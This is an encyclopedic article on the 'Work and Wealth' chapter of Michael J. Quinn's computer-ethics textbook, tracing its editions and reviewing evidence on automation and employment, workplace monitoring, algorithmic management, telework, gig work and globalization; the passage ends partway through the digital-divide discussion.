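# Michael J. Quinn on automation, AI and work: the "Work and Wealth" chapter of Ethics for the Information Age

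## The textbook and how its chapter on work changed, 2004 to 2026

*Ethics for the Information Age* is an American textbook on computer ethics, the study of right and wrong in making and using computers. Michael J. Quinn, a computer scientist, wrote all nine editions, and Pearson publishes them (the early ones under its Addison-Wesley imprint). Most of the book covers topics such as spam, copyright, privacy, hacking and faulty software, but one chapter, "Work and Wealth", is about the economy. In it Quinn discusses automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people did before, and the old fear that it brings technological unemployment, the loss of work that occurs when machines replace labor faster than new jobs appear. The rest of the chapter covers changes in the workplace, global trade, and who gains from information technology and who does not.

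According to Pearson's biography for the eighth edition of Quinn's *Ethics for the Information Age* (2020), he took a first degree in mathematics at Gonzaga University and a master's in computer science at Wisconsin–Madison, worked for two years as a software engineer at the electronics company Tektronix, and then completed a doctorate at Washington State University. He spent 24 years as a professor at the University of New Hampshire and Oregon State University, where he specialized in parallel computing, the use of many processors on one problem at the same time, and he wrote textbooks on the subject. He turned to computer ethics in the early 2000s and became dean of the College of Science and Engineering at Seattle University in 2007. Pearson's biography still lists him as dean, but Simpson (2022), in *Honoring Seattle University's 2021-2022 Retirees*, reported his retirement after 15 years,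 and the university's *Faculty and Staff* page lists a chemist, Jennifer Loertscher, as interim dean. He now advises AI and Faith, an organization concerned with religion and AI. Its profile of him, *Michael J. Quinn*, adds that he has also retired as director of the university's Initiative in Ethics and Transformative Technologies.

### Readers and method

In its description of the 2020 printing, Pearson recommends Quinn's book for college students at all levels, with some experience of computers and the Internet as the only prerequisite. The book is best suited to a "computers and society" course in a department of computer science, business or philosophy. According to AI and Faith, more than 125 colleges and universities were using it. Ancis (2025) made the ninth edition the required textbook for an upper-level course at the New Jersey Institute of Technology that includes a unit on work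 and robotics.

The second chapter sets out the method for all the others. Quinn introduces a series of ethical theories, gives the case for and against each, and later applies several of them to the same problem. Gao, in *Book Review*, counted eight theories in the fifth edition; Pearson counts nine in the eighth. The added theory is virtue ethics, which Quinn had earlier covered only in his chapter on professional ethics. The second chapter also has a section called "Comparing Workable Ethical Theories", which implies that he considers some of the theories unworkable.

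Four of the ethical theories Quinn covers matter for the arguments about work. Kantianism, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that an act is right only if one could want everyone to follow the rule behind it, and only if it treats people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of happiness over unhappiness among everyone it affects. Social contract theory bases morality on the rules that rational people would accept for their mutual benefit, provided that others follow them too. Quinn includes John Rawls under this heading, who held that inequalities of wealth are just only if, among other conditions, they benefit the worst off. Virtue ethics holds that the right act is what a person of good character would do in the circumstances.

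The book leaves students to decide for themselves. Pearson advertised the seventh edition (2016) as offering "an impartial look at the problems technology both solves and creates". Gao, who teaches library and information science, found the book balanced and recommended it, but thought it a little light for anyone studying ethics in depth and acknowledged that some readers would prefer guidelines to discussion. The book's impartiality also makes it harder to tell what Quinn himself believes. He thought students should meet the arguments he presents under "the case for" something, but he may or may not accept them.

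### Nine editions and their dates

The editions are easy to misdate because the copyright year is usually later than the year of publication. Porter (2010), in *CS-305*, assigned the fourth edition for a Portland State University class beginning in March 2010 and listed the book's date in the syllabus as "2011 (huh?)".

| Edition | Published | Copyright year |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 2004 | 2005 |
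| Second | November 2005 | 2006 |
| Third | February 2008 | 2009 |
| Fourth | by March 2010, possibly 2009 | 2011 |
| Fifth | February 2012 | probably 2013 |
| Sixth | 2014 or January 2015 | probably 2015 |
| Seventh | February 2016 | 2017 |
| Eighth | March 2019 | 2020 |
| Ninth | March 2024 | 2025 |
| Ninth, global edition | October 2025 | 2026 |

The publication dates for the first three editions come from booksellers, who list them as Quinn (2004), Quinn (2005) and Quinn (2008). Libraries date the same editions a year later, as Quinn (2005), Quinn (2006) and Quinn (2009). The fourth edition is harder to date because libraries list it as Quinn (2011), but an international version of *Ethics for the information age* is dated 2009. A retailer gives 24 February 2012 as the date of the fifth edition, Quinn (2012), and a library copy listed as Quinn (2013) is probably the same edition. The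 only date for the sixth is a German bookseller's "January 2015", which may be just the copyright year with a month added.

The dates are firmer from the seventh edition on. The same bookseller dates the seventh to 18 February 2016, though a German library catalog lists it as Quinn (2017). Pearson dates Quinn's eighth edition (2019) to 5 March 2019, but another Pearson page gives March 2020, perhaps for a different format. Pearson published Quinn's ninth edition (2024) on 12 March 2024 and Quinn's global edition (2025), sold outside North America, on 13 October 2025. One bookshop lists a paperback of the global edition, Quinn (2026), for February 2026.

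These gaps affect which developments in technology and jobs the chapter could cover. Quinn finished the "2017" edition no later than the start of 2016. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, between the eighth and ninth editions, so only the ninth can contain anything about it.

### What the public record can show

Pearson does not offer the book's text for free. Anyone can consult contents lists, the publisher's descriptions, library records and lecture slides for free, but each has its own weakness. A contents list shows which topics Quinn thought worth a heading and, where there are page numbers, roughly how much room he gave them, but it does not show his reasoning. The publisher's descriptions are advertisements, so they are useful for finding what is new in an edition but not what Quinn cut.

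The slides come closest to the chapter's arguments. Pearson supplies instructors with a set for each edition that summarizes the chapter point by point, so the slides are good evidence of which points it covers, though not of how Quinn put them. They can also lag behind the text, and old sets stay online for years. The copy posted as Montana State University's *Work and Wealth* has employment figures that stop at 2008. Instructors also rewrite the slides. The lecture posted as the University of British Columbia's *Work and Wealth* carries the label "Based on slides © 2011 Pearson Education" and includes a class debate on whether automation will bring an era of high unemployment, with students assigned to a side by the last digit of their phone number. The debate is very much in the spirit of the book, but the lecturer may well have added it.

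### The chapter in 2005, 2012 and 2016

The earliest detailed contents list in circulation for Quinn's *Ethics for the Information Age* is from the second edition, although it carries the first edition's ISBN. It includes a section on the REAL ID Act, which Congress passed in 2005, a year after the first edition came out. It also has sections on Internet addiction and on *MGM v. Grokster*, a lawsuit over file sharing, both of which Pearson advertised as new in the second edition. A section on "Foreign Competition" fits the third new topic Pearson advertised, the prospect of China and India reducing American dominance in information technology. The list cannot be from the third edition or later, because it puts "Work and Wealth" before "Professional Ethics", and those editions reverse the order.

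It is less certain that the 2004 edition had the chapter. Pearson's synopsis of that edition does not mention work, but this is weak evidence that the chapter was missing. Pearson's synopsis of the second edition also omits the chapter from its survey of the later chapters, and that edition certainly had it.

Detailed lists also exist for the fifth and seventh editions, though the one for the fifth was drawn up before publication. Comparing the lists gives a fair picture of eleven years of revision.

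| | Second edition (2005) | Fifth edition (2012) | Seventh edition (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the book | Eighth of nine chapters | Last of ten | Last of ten |
| Opening topic | "Automation and Unemployment" | "Automation and Unemployment" | "Automation and Employment" |
| Case study on automation | None | None | "The Canceled Vacation" |
| Short-term work | "Temporary Work" | "Temporary Work" | "The Gig Economy" |
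| Added under the digital divide | – | "Net Neutrality" | "Massive Open Online Courses" |
| College access | "Access to Public Colleges" | Gone | Gone |

The chapter's structure hardly changed. All three editions cover the same five subjects in the same order: automation, changes in the workplace, globalization, the digital divide (the gap between people who have access to information technology and people who do not), and the "winner-take-all" society, in which a few top performers receive a disproportionate share of the rewards. Quinn always began the discussion of automation with job destruction, followed by job creation and the effects of higher productivity, and he included a section called "Rise of the Robots?" as early as 2005. The chapter also covered telework, meaning work away from the employer's usual premises, and the monitoring of employees from the second edition on. The part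 on globalization kept the same five headings throughout, so students in 2016 were still reading about unemployment after the dot-com bust, the collapse of Internet companies at the start of the century.

Gao's account of the fifth edition lists the chapter's unifying questions, including whether automation increases unemployment and whether information technology widens the gap between rich and poor. Both would have suited the second edition equally well.

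Some of the changes reflect current events. The gig economy, which is work done as short jobs for clients and often found through an app, replaced "Temporary Work." By 2012 the chapter had added net neutrality, the principle that Internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and by 2016 it had added free online university courses.

Quinn renamed the opening topic from "Automation and Unemployment" to "Automation and Employment" sometime between the fifth and seventh editions. Unlike the old title, the new one doesn't imply that automation reduces employment. It also describes the contents better, since the headings underneath had always covered both the destruction and the creation of jobs. Quinn may only have been tidying, so the new title doesn't show that he changed his mind.

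The section on public colleges that Quinn cut had included an "Ethical Analysis" of rising tuition, the only such analysis named in the chapter's headings. In the fifth edition, no heading in "Work and Wealth" mentions a case study or an ethical evaluation, which is odd in a book based on applying ethical theories to cases. By 2016 Quinn had filled this gap with "The Canceled Vacation," which he placed in the part on automation.

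That case study also accounts for the growth in automation's share of the chapter. Going by the pages on which sections begin, automation took up about 11 of the 40 pages of main text in the fifth edition and about 11 of 33 in the seventh, a rise from just over a quarter to a third. The case study fills two of those 11 pages in the seventh edition, and without it automation's share is about what it had been. The rise is therefore weak evidence that automation was replacing trade as the chief worry about jobs, although globalization did shrink from about seven pages to four. The robots section also shrank, from about five pages to four. In both editions Quinn gave job destruction about three pages and job creation about one, although the discussion of productivity that follows may make the coverage more balanced.

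Each chapter ends with an interview. The interview for "Work and Wealth" was with Jerry Berman, a specialist in Internet policy, in the second edition and with Martin Ford, a writer on automation, in the seventh. Gao noted a new interviewee for the chapter in the fifth edition, so Ford's interview probably first appeared in 2012.

### The ninth edition

Pearson describes the ninth edition as "extensively updated". It lists updates on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request), particularly ChatGPT; the impact of COVID-19; and the role of social media in protests. Pearson also says that new material follows the beta version of Computer Science Curricula 2023, a set of recommendations for university courses from two professional computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, and an AI society, the AAAI. Pearson has long promoted the book this way, and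 sold the second edition as covering everything in the "Social and Professional Issues" course of the 2001 model curricula.

None of this shows how "Work and Wealth" changed. Pearson's pages for the American and global versions list ten chapter titles and two appendices, in the same order as the eighth edition, but no sections, and no preface or slides for the ninth appear to be public. Generative AI could be covered in the chapter on work, but it would fit just as easily under copyright or in the appendix on plagiarism. The chapter is more likely to cover COVID-19, because the second, fifth and seventh editions had a section on telework and Quinn probably returned to the subject after 2020, though the pandemic also raised questions about privacy and false information. The global edition came out later but gives no further evidence, because Pearson announces much the same new topics for it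 and cites the same beta curriculum.

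## The case that automation destroys jobs and the case that it creates them

Quinn opens "Work and Wealth" with a question economists have debated for two centuries, whether automation destroys jobs or creates them. *Teaching the Economics of Automation* (Jahangir, 2024) recounts that David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill thought labor-saving machines could reduce employment even in the long run, while Jean-Baptiste Say expected new jobs to eventually replace the lost ones. The publisher's slides contain a modern version of each position.

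### Jobs lost

The case that automation destroys jobs rests mainly on the decline in American factory employment. According to the older slides, posted by Montana State University, manufacturing employment fell by 31 percent, from 19.4 million jobs in 1979 to 13.5 million in 2008, while the population grew by 35 percent. Relative to population, factory jobs roughly halved. The slides for the seventh and eighth editions extend the count to 2011, when 11.7 million jobs remained, 40 percent fewer than in 1979. But the additional 1.8 million jobs were lost in three years that included the worst recession since the 1930s, and machines can hardly have improved enough in that time to explain the loss.

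The older slides also list secretaries and clerks, accountants and bookkeepers, and middle managers as white-collar workers displaced by automation, but give no figures. One slide cites General Motors, which left bankruptcy in 2009 with 30 percent fewer employees. This is a poor example of automation destroying jobs because the company went bankrupt after its sales collapsed.

The last item under job destruction is a finding by Juliet Schor, who studies work and consumption, that the American work week got longer between 1979 and 1990. This fits with job destruction if employers lay off some of their staff and give the rest more to do, though machines that take over work might be expected to shorten hours. According to another slide, layoffs may also put more stress on the white-collar workers who remain.

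### Jobs created

The "automation optimists", as the slides call them, accept that machines eliminate jobs but think this is only the first step. A company that automates can make its product more cheaply. If it lowers the price, people buy more, so the company still needs some of its workers. Customers who would have bought the product anyway also see their real incomes rise, meaning their pay buys more, and they spend the money they save on other things, which other people have to make. Jahangir cites an example from a review by the economist Deschacht, in which automation took over many of an airline pilot's tasks but also made flying cheaper, and the growth in air travel increased the demand for pilots. Jahangir also lists an effect missing from Quinn's slides, the appearance of new kinds of work in new industries.

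Martin Carnoy, an economist at Stanford, supports the optimists by pointing out that people work less than they did a century ago. His claim is compatible with Schor's because the two compare different periods. American factory workers worked close to 60 hours a week around 1900, so the week could shorten a great deal over the century and still lengthen a little in the 1980s. Schor's finding is more disputed than Carnoy's. John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey had people keep diaries of their time for *Time for Life* (1997) and found that Americans had gained free time since the 1960s.

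Whether the new jobs outnumber the old ones depends on the amounts of labor and spending involved. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the book. Suppose a product takes one hour of labor to make and sells for $100, and people buy 1,000 of them. A new machine cuts the labor to half an hour, the price falls to $75, and sales rise to 1,100. The industry now needs 550 hours of labor instead of 1,000. Buyers spend $82,500 on the product instead of $100,000, which leaves them $17,500 to spend on other goods. How much work that spending creates depends on how much labor those goods require.

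| Hours of work | Before | After, if other goods need an hour per $50 | After, if other goods need an hour per $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the product | 1,000 | 550 | 550 |
| Making the other goods | – | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |

In the first case, work shrinks by 100 hours, and in the second it grows by 50. The break-even point is about $39 of spending per hour of labor. The optimists' mechanism is therefore real, but it doesn't guarantee that the lost work will be replaced.

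The industry itself would have to sell 2,000 units to keep all its workers. Its customers would then be spending $150,000 on the product, and the extra $50,000 would probably come out of other industries' sales.

The size of the price cut matters just as much. Economists call machines that replace workers without making production much cheaper "so-so automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. If the machine in the illustration had brought the price down only to $98 and sales up to 1,010, the industry would have lost 495 hours of work. Buyers would have saved $1,020, enough to pay for about 20 hours of work at $50 an hour. Acemoglu and Restrepo blame some so-so automation on tax rules that favor equipment over employees.

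The illustration also favors the optimists by assuming that the company passes its savings on and that buyers spend them. Jahangir notes that the gains from automation tend to go to people with high incomes, who save a larger share of their income, so total demand may fall short. The illustration also leaves out the lost wages of the people who worked the 450 hours, who will spend less until they find other work. But it also leaves out the labor that goes into building and maintaining the machine, which would help the optimists' case.

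### What the factory figures can prove

Manufacturing employment is a poor measure of automation's effect on jobs because it falls whether a company buys a robot or moves production abroad. One of the optimists' points has the same weakness. According to the Montana State University slides, the number of manufacturing jobs in the world was increasing. That is some comfort to anyone who fears the end of factory work, but the total could have risen while companies moved jobs from Ohio to Guangdong, without automation creating any of them.

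The decline has also stopped, at least for now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Manufacturing* (2026) puts American manufacturing employment at 12.58 million in December 2025, a recent low. By November 2026 factories had added 117,000 jobs, according to a Chinese newspaper's summary of the official data, 每日经济新闻's *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026). The latest total is therefore about 12.7 million, 35 percent below 1979 but a million above the 2011 figure on Quinn's slides. Robots became cheaper and better throughout those years, so factory employment does not fall steadily as robots improve.

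The recent part of the recovery may not last. Chinn (2026) points out in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* that a separate series from the payroll company ADP is almost flat. Baker (2026) explains in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* that the government checks its monthly survey against unemployment insurance records each year, and that the preliminary results of the latest check lower the estimate of manufacturing jobs.

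### Who gets the new jobs

Even where the optimists are right about the total number of jobs, they do not specify who will get the new ones, when, or at what wage. For example, American manufacturers cut 244,000 production jobs between 2015 and 2025 and added 358,000 in management and business, according to International Business Times' *American Factories Are Hiring Again. But The Jobs They're Offering Are Changing* (2026). That is a net gain of 114,000 jobs, but few of the new jobs would suit a laid-off machine operator. The growth in management and business jobs is also at odds with the older slides, which count middle managers among the workers automation displaces. Chinn also finds very little recovery in blue-collar employment in the latest figures.

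The new industries may not need many people. Skidelsky (2019), in *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, describes an argument by Martin Ford, the writer whose interview closes the chapter in the seventh edition. Ford thinks that information technology has become a utility like electricity, and that any successful new industry will use it from the start. Shops and restaurants, which employ a lot of people, would then lose jobs to businesses that employ few. In the illustration's terms, Ford expects consumers to spend their savings on goods that need an hour of labor per $100 or $200, rather than per $35. This is a forecast, but it rightly questions the optimists' assumption about how much labor the new spending will require.

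Americans were already having this debate in 1964, when President Johnson appointed a commission on automation. David Autor's *Why Are there Still So Many Jobs* (2015) quotes the commission's conclusion that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission still took the harm to people who lost their jobs seriously. A newspaper of the time reported that it wanted a guaranteed minimum income for every family, two years of free further education, and the government to act as employer of last resort.

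### Evidence from robots and tasks

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), also by Acemoglu and Restrepo, is the best-known attempt to isolate the effect of machines. They divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, and followed them from 1990 to 2007. Some zones had long specialized in industries that later adopted robots, such as car making. To make sure they were measuring progress in robotics and not the troubles of particular American industries, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. They also controlled for competition from Chinese imports, which is not possible with the raw factory figures alone.

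They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. This is equivalent to about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or some 400,000 over the period. These national estimates allow for the benefit that other places get from cheaper goods, and that allowance depends on an economic model. The losses within the affected zones were larger.

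The study is good evidence that automation destroys jobs, since the price and income effects were evidently too weak to replace all the lost jobs. But 400,000 is small compared with the millions of factory jobs that the United States lost in those decades. Industrial robots are only one kind of automation, so the figure doesn't cover others such as accounting software or computer-controlled machine tools.

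Autor explains why some jobs survive automation better than others. A job consists of many tasks, and a machine usually takes over only some of them. If the remaining tasks are essential, they become more valuable, because each worker can now get more done. Bank tellers are Autor's main example. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. With cash machines, banks needed fewer tellers per branch, so they opened more branches, and tellers spent more time selling services and dealing with customers. Teller employment has since fallen a long way, which suggests that this kind of protection can be temporary.

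The same account can also explain the white-collar jobs on Quinn's slides. Computers were good at tasks that a programmer could reduce to rules, such as bookkeeping and filing, and bad at tasks that people do without being able to explain how, such as managing a team or cleaning a hotel room. Clerical and production jobs, which tended to be in the middle of the pay scale, involved many rule-based tasks. Employment therefore grew at the top and bottom of the scale and shrank in the middle. Autor was writing before generative AI, which can do many tasks that nobody has reduced to rules.

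Later research found a different result in Germany, which has far more robots per worker than the United States. Using a similar method, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021) that robots displaced manufacturing jobs there but that new service jobs fully made up for the losses. Many existing factory workers stayed at the same plant and took on new tasks, while most of the harm fell on young people entering the labor market. Since the same technology had different effects in two rich countries, institutions and employers' choices probably also affect what happens to jobs.

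Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that most Americans now work in job specialties that have appeared since 1940. This is about the strongest support there is for the optimists. But they also found that new work since 1980 has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, whereas earlier it had included many factory and office jobs with middling pay. Automation's tendency to reduce the demand for labor grew stronger over the same four decades.

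### Goods instead of leisure

Higher productivity can lead to shorter working hours instead of layoffs or more goods. In the illustration where total work falls from 1,000 hours to 900, employers could dismiss a tenth of the workers, or everyone could work a tenth less. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour work week within a century. According to the Montana State University slides, people have instead used their higher productivity to raise their material standard of living.

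Schor pointed out in *The Overworked American* (1992) that American productivity had more than doubled since 1948, so workers could have had the 1948 standard of living for less than half the hours. Few people would want to live as Americans did in 1948, but workers could have taken some of the gain as free time. Schor doubted that they had freely chosen goods over time off, because employers set the hours and often find it cheaper to get more hours out of a few people than to hire and insure more people.

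The slides contrast modern workers with those of the ancient and medieval world, who worked seasonally and slowly, resisted working once they had enough money, and worked less when wages rose. The slides attribute the slow pace to a shortage of calories, which makes the comparison less flattering to the past.

A lecturer at the University of British Columbia who adapted Pearson's 2011 slides made the point more directly, telling students that "we have exchanged leisure time for possessions" and asking whether they would accept a much lower standard of living for much more free time. The same lecture includes the claim that North Americans work longer hours than people did at other times in history. That may be true compared with medieval peasants, but Carnoy's comparison shows that it is wrong for the factory workers of 1900.

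### "The Canceled Vacation"

The chapter's case study is about choosing between taking a vacation now and waiting for a promised trip later. The publisher's slides include an act-utilitarian calculation, which adds up the happiness from each option. Going now scores 2 and waiting scores 0.75, so by this calculation the right choice is to go now.

The score for waiting is low because the later trip might not happen. A trip worth 3 with a one in four chance of taking place scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the later trip were certain, it would be the better choice, since going now is worth only 2. If *p* is the probability of the promised trip, waiting is worth 3*p*, which exceeds 2 once *p* is more than two-thirds. Going now is therefore better at 60 percent (1.8 against 2), but waiting is better at 70 percent (2.1 against 2).

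The Kantian analysis finds no wrongdoing. A sincere promise of a trip that may fall through is not a lie, so the verdict does not change at a probability of two-thirds or any other. This makes the case a good classroom exercise, because students can see that one theory depends heavily on a guess about the future while the Kantian one hardly does. The case has no bearing on whether automation reduces employment.

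### The verdict so far

According to the slides for the eighth edition, mass unemployment has not occurred where automation is used most.

This was true when the edition came out in 2019 and still is. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *November Jobs Report*), although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 159.3 million jobs outside farming in October, compared with about 90 million in 1979, when factories employed 7 million more people than they do now. South Korea, which has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, has had an unemployment rate of around 3 percent in recent years.

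The summary is weaker than it may appear, though. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, while the losses Acemoglu and Restrepo found were in the share of the whole population with a job. Low unemployment in a country with many robots also does not prove that robots are harmless. Companies have more reason to automate where workers are scarce, as they are in South Korea's aging population, so low unemployment there may be partly a cause of automation rather than a result.

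## Monitoring, gig work, globalization and unequal rewards, 2011 to 2020

Even if automation doesn't change the number of jobs, information technology can affect how closely employers watch their staff, where people work, whom they compete with and how much they earn. These subjects take up the other two-thirds of "Work and Wealth", and some of the publisher's slides on them are more dated than others.

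| Subject | Slides from about 2011 | Slides for the seventh and eighth editions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 82% of companies monitor employees in some way | Two-thirds of companies monitor Internet use |
| Telework | About 20% of Americans do some | 37% |
| App-based work | No mention | Table on the status of drivers (eighth) |
| Golf | Jim Furyk earned 99 times as much as Brian Bateman in 2009 | $436,610 per tournament against $8,483 (eighth) |
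| Chief executives' pay | 400 times a production worker's | 400 times, a figure from 2003 (eighth) |

Most of the older figures come from the copy at Montana State University. Its slide numbering has a gap, so an instructor may have removed a slide on temporary work. The older pay ratio comes from the University of British Columbia lecture, where it is the subject of a class debate.

### Monitoring

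The 82 percent figure covers monitoring of any kind and the two-thirds figure covers only Internet use, so the drop does not mean that surveillance declined. The two-thirds figure probably comes from a 2007 survey of 304 companies, in which 66 percent monitored Internet connections and 45 percent tracked keystrokes, content or time at the keyboard, according to the American Management Association's *The Latest on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* (2019). If so, it was already 12 years old when the eighth edition came out. The association had also found nearly two-thirds in 2001 (PLANSPONSOR, *Employer Surveillance Increases*) and 76 percent in 2005 (Management-Issues, *Ever get the feeling you're being watched*), so there was no steady trend.

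The share of companies that monitor is also a poor measure of how many people they watch. Most firms in the 2001 survey checked only occasionally. FMLink's *More employers monitoring Internet use and email, says survey* (2001) reports a Privacy Foundation estimate from that year that just over a third of Americans who used the Internet at work were under continuous surveillance.

In the older slides, the main purpose of monitoring is to catch people misusing company equipment, and only 10 percent of firms use it to gauge productivity. The later slides add that monitoring keeps workers focused on their tasks but lowers their job satisfaction. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 independent samples, which can be used to check both parts of that claim. Monitoring had a correlation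 of −0.10 with job satisfaction and 0.11 with stress. These effects are small, with monitoring accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in satisfaction between workers. The correlation with performance was −0.01, which is practically zero.

So the slides are right about satisfaction, but any gain in focus does not improve performance on average. Employers expect monitoring to help because employees have a reason to slack off when nobody can observe them. But monitoring also signals distrust, and people who feel distrusted may put in less effort. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more misconduct, such as deliberately working slowly, among monitored employees. Monitoring can still improve performance in some cases. In one experiment they cite, airline captains cut their fuel use when they had a specific target to meet. Across the studies, though, performance targets seemed to make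 the effects on well-being worse.

### Software that directs and scores workers

Since the eighth edition, the debate has moved from catching misuse to "algorithmic management", the use of software to do some of a manager's work, such as assigning shifts, setting targets and rating performance. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 managers and found that 90 percent of those in the United States worked for firms with at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. But Desmarais (2025) reported on a study for the European Commission that estimated that only a quarter of European workplaces used algorithmic management.

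Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. The OECD counted any of 15 uses, including ordinary scheduling software, whether or not the tools used AI. The Commission's study counted workplaces that automate decisions traditionally made by managers. The OECD's narrower figures are more informative. In the four European countries, 67 percent of managers reported tools for monitoring workers and 35 percent reported tools for evaluating them.

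Of the managers who use the tools, 60 percent thought their decisions had improved, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision.

The best evidence on health across occupations comes from a 2022 telephone survey of 27,242 European workers. Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026) analyzed it in *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*. They counted how many of three functions each worker's employer used: monitoring, allocating tasks and having performance rated by others. Each additional function was associated with 6 to 11 percent higher odds of a work-related health problem. The increase was largest for headaches and eyestrain. In a group where 36 percent of workers have that problem, one more function would raise the share to about 38 percent. Monitoring was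 the only function linked to all five health problems in the study.

Müller and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results cannot show that software made anyone ill. Employers with more demanding jobs may also be more likely to buy the software. The researchers did adjust for time pressure, bullying and three other known sources of stress, added together in a single score. Each extra point on that score was associated with 44 to 85 percent higher odds of a health problem, a much stronger association than for each added software function.

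### Telework

Telework may have grown more slowly than the change from 20 to 37 percent suggests. The newer number matches a 2015 Gallup poll in which 37 percent of American workers said they had *ever* telecommuted, while the older slide refers to people who were doing some telework at the time. Neither figure shows how many days people worked at home, which is the better measure. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated in *The Evolution of Work from Home* (2023) that Americans worked 7 percent of their paid days at home in 2019 and 28 percent in mid-2023. The pandemic changed telework far more than the years between the two sets of slides did.

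The older slides list eight advantages of telework, among them higher productivity, better morale and lower overheads, and eight disadvantages, among them isolation, weaker control by managers and longer hours for the same pay. Some of the advantages and disadvantages may describe the same fact from two points of view. In *Does Working from Home Work?* (2015), Bloom and colleagues used a lottery to assign volunteers at a Chinese travel company's call center to work at home or in the office. Performance at home rose by 13 percent, with about 9 points coming from more minutes worked per shift, because people took fewer breaks and sick days. The home workers quit half as often, but they were less likely to be promoted than office workers who performed equally well, which supports the slides' point that teleworkers are less visible.

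Working at home for part of the week seems to avoid the promotion problem. The same company later tried two days a week at home with 1,612 employees. In *Hybrid Working from Home Improves Retention without Damaging Performance* (2024), Bloom and colleagues found that resignations fell by a third, with no measurable harm to performance or promotions.

### Drivers between two categories

A table in the slides for the eighth edition places drivers who find passengers through an app between employees and independent contractors. American employees generally have a right to a minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance, and contractors do not. Like contractors, drivers choose their own hours and supply their own cars. But a contractor such as a plumber normally quotes a price and builds up a list of customers, whereas a ride-hailing company sets the fare, picks the passenger and can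 remove a driver with low ratings.

Courts and legislatures have had the same difficulty. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", an intermediate category in British law that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. California passed a law in 2019 that would have made most drivers employees. A year later, voters exempted the app companies from it in return for some guaranteed benefits.

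The slides also cover the dispute over whether gig work is a good deal. Supporters point to its flexibility and critics to falling pay, and both claims have some support. Keith Chen and colleagues estimated in *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019) that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from driving as they would have with less flexible hours. But drivers' average monthly earnings from apps fell by 53 percent between 2013 and 2017, according to the JPMorgan Chase Institute's *The Online Platform Economy in 2018*. The institute used bank records, which do not include hours, so part of the fall may come from people who drove only occasionally.

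Flexibility may hold pay down. Anyone with a suitable car can start driving, so a rise in fares attracts more drivers, who then spend more time waiting. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (2023), Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle found that hourly earnings returned to roughly their old level within about two months of a fare increase. Gig workers may also have less freedom than they appear to. *Algorithmic Management and Gig-Worker Sentiment over Time* reviews research in which pricing, ratings and job allocation shape the decisions of workers who are formally free to choose their hours. In *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026), Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues describe how these methods have spread beyond apps to logistics, retail and health care.

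### Globalization from an American standpoint

Many workers, unlike app drivers who compete within one city, face competition from abroad because communication is cheap. According to the Montana State University slides, companies have had software teams in India since the 1980s, partly to save money and partly to have someone on duty for more hours of the day.

The slides give four arguments for globalization: it increases competition, people in poorer countries deserve jobs too, trade is a proven way for a poor country to become prosperous, and jobs around the world reduce unrest. The four arguments against it are that it subordinates the United States to the World Trade Organization, makes Americans compete with foreigners who lack decent wages and benefits, speeds up the loss of American factory and office jobs, and hurts workers in foreign countries.

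Three of the four objections are about harm to the United States. An Indian student might well object, for example, to the subsidies that help American farmers undersell foreign ones. An act utilitarian counts everyone's happiness equally, so the three objections would succeed only if American losses outweighed the gains of much poorer people elsewhere. The World Bank estimates that close to 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty over four decades, and exports were one of several causes.

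The American losses were real, however. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports, and found that the damage was concentrated in particular places. The objection about the WTO is weaker now, because the United States blocked appointments to the organization's appeals body until it stopped functioning in December 2019, and a losing country can now prevent a final ruling by appealing.

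The older slides also cover the H-1B visa, which lets companies bring in skilled foreigners for up to six years. The annual limit on the slide, 65,000 visas plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, still applies. But the slide is wrong that a company must show no qualified American is available. Most employers only have to promise to pay the prevailing wage and not to worsen conditions for other staff. The companies that must try to recruit Americans first are mainly those that depend heavily on H-1B workers.

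### Does the digital divide close?

The chapter separates the global divide, between countries, from the social divide, between groups within a country. It then describes two models of how a technology spreads, from the political scientist Pippa Norris's *Digital Divide* (2001). In the normalization model, richer people adopt the technology first, but others catch up until all groups use it equally. In the stratification model, the gap persists because the groups that start late also level off at a lower rate of use.

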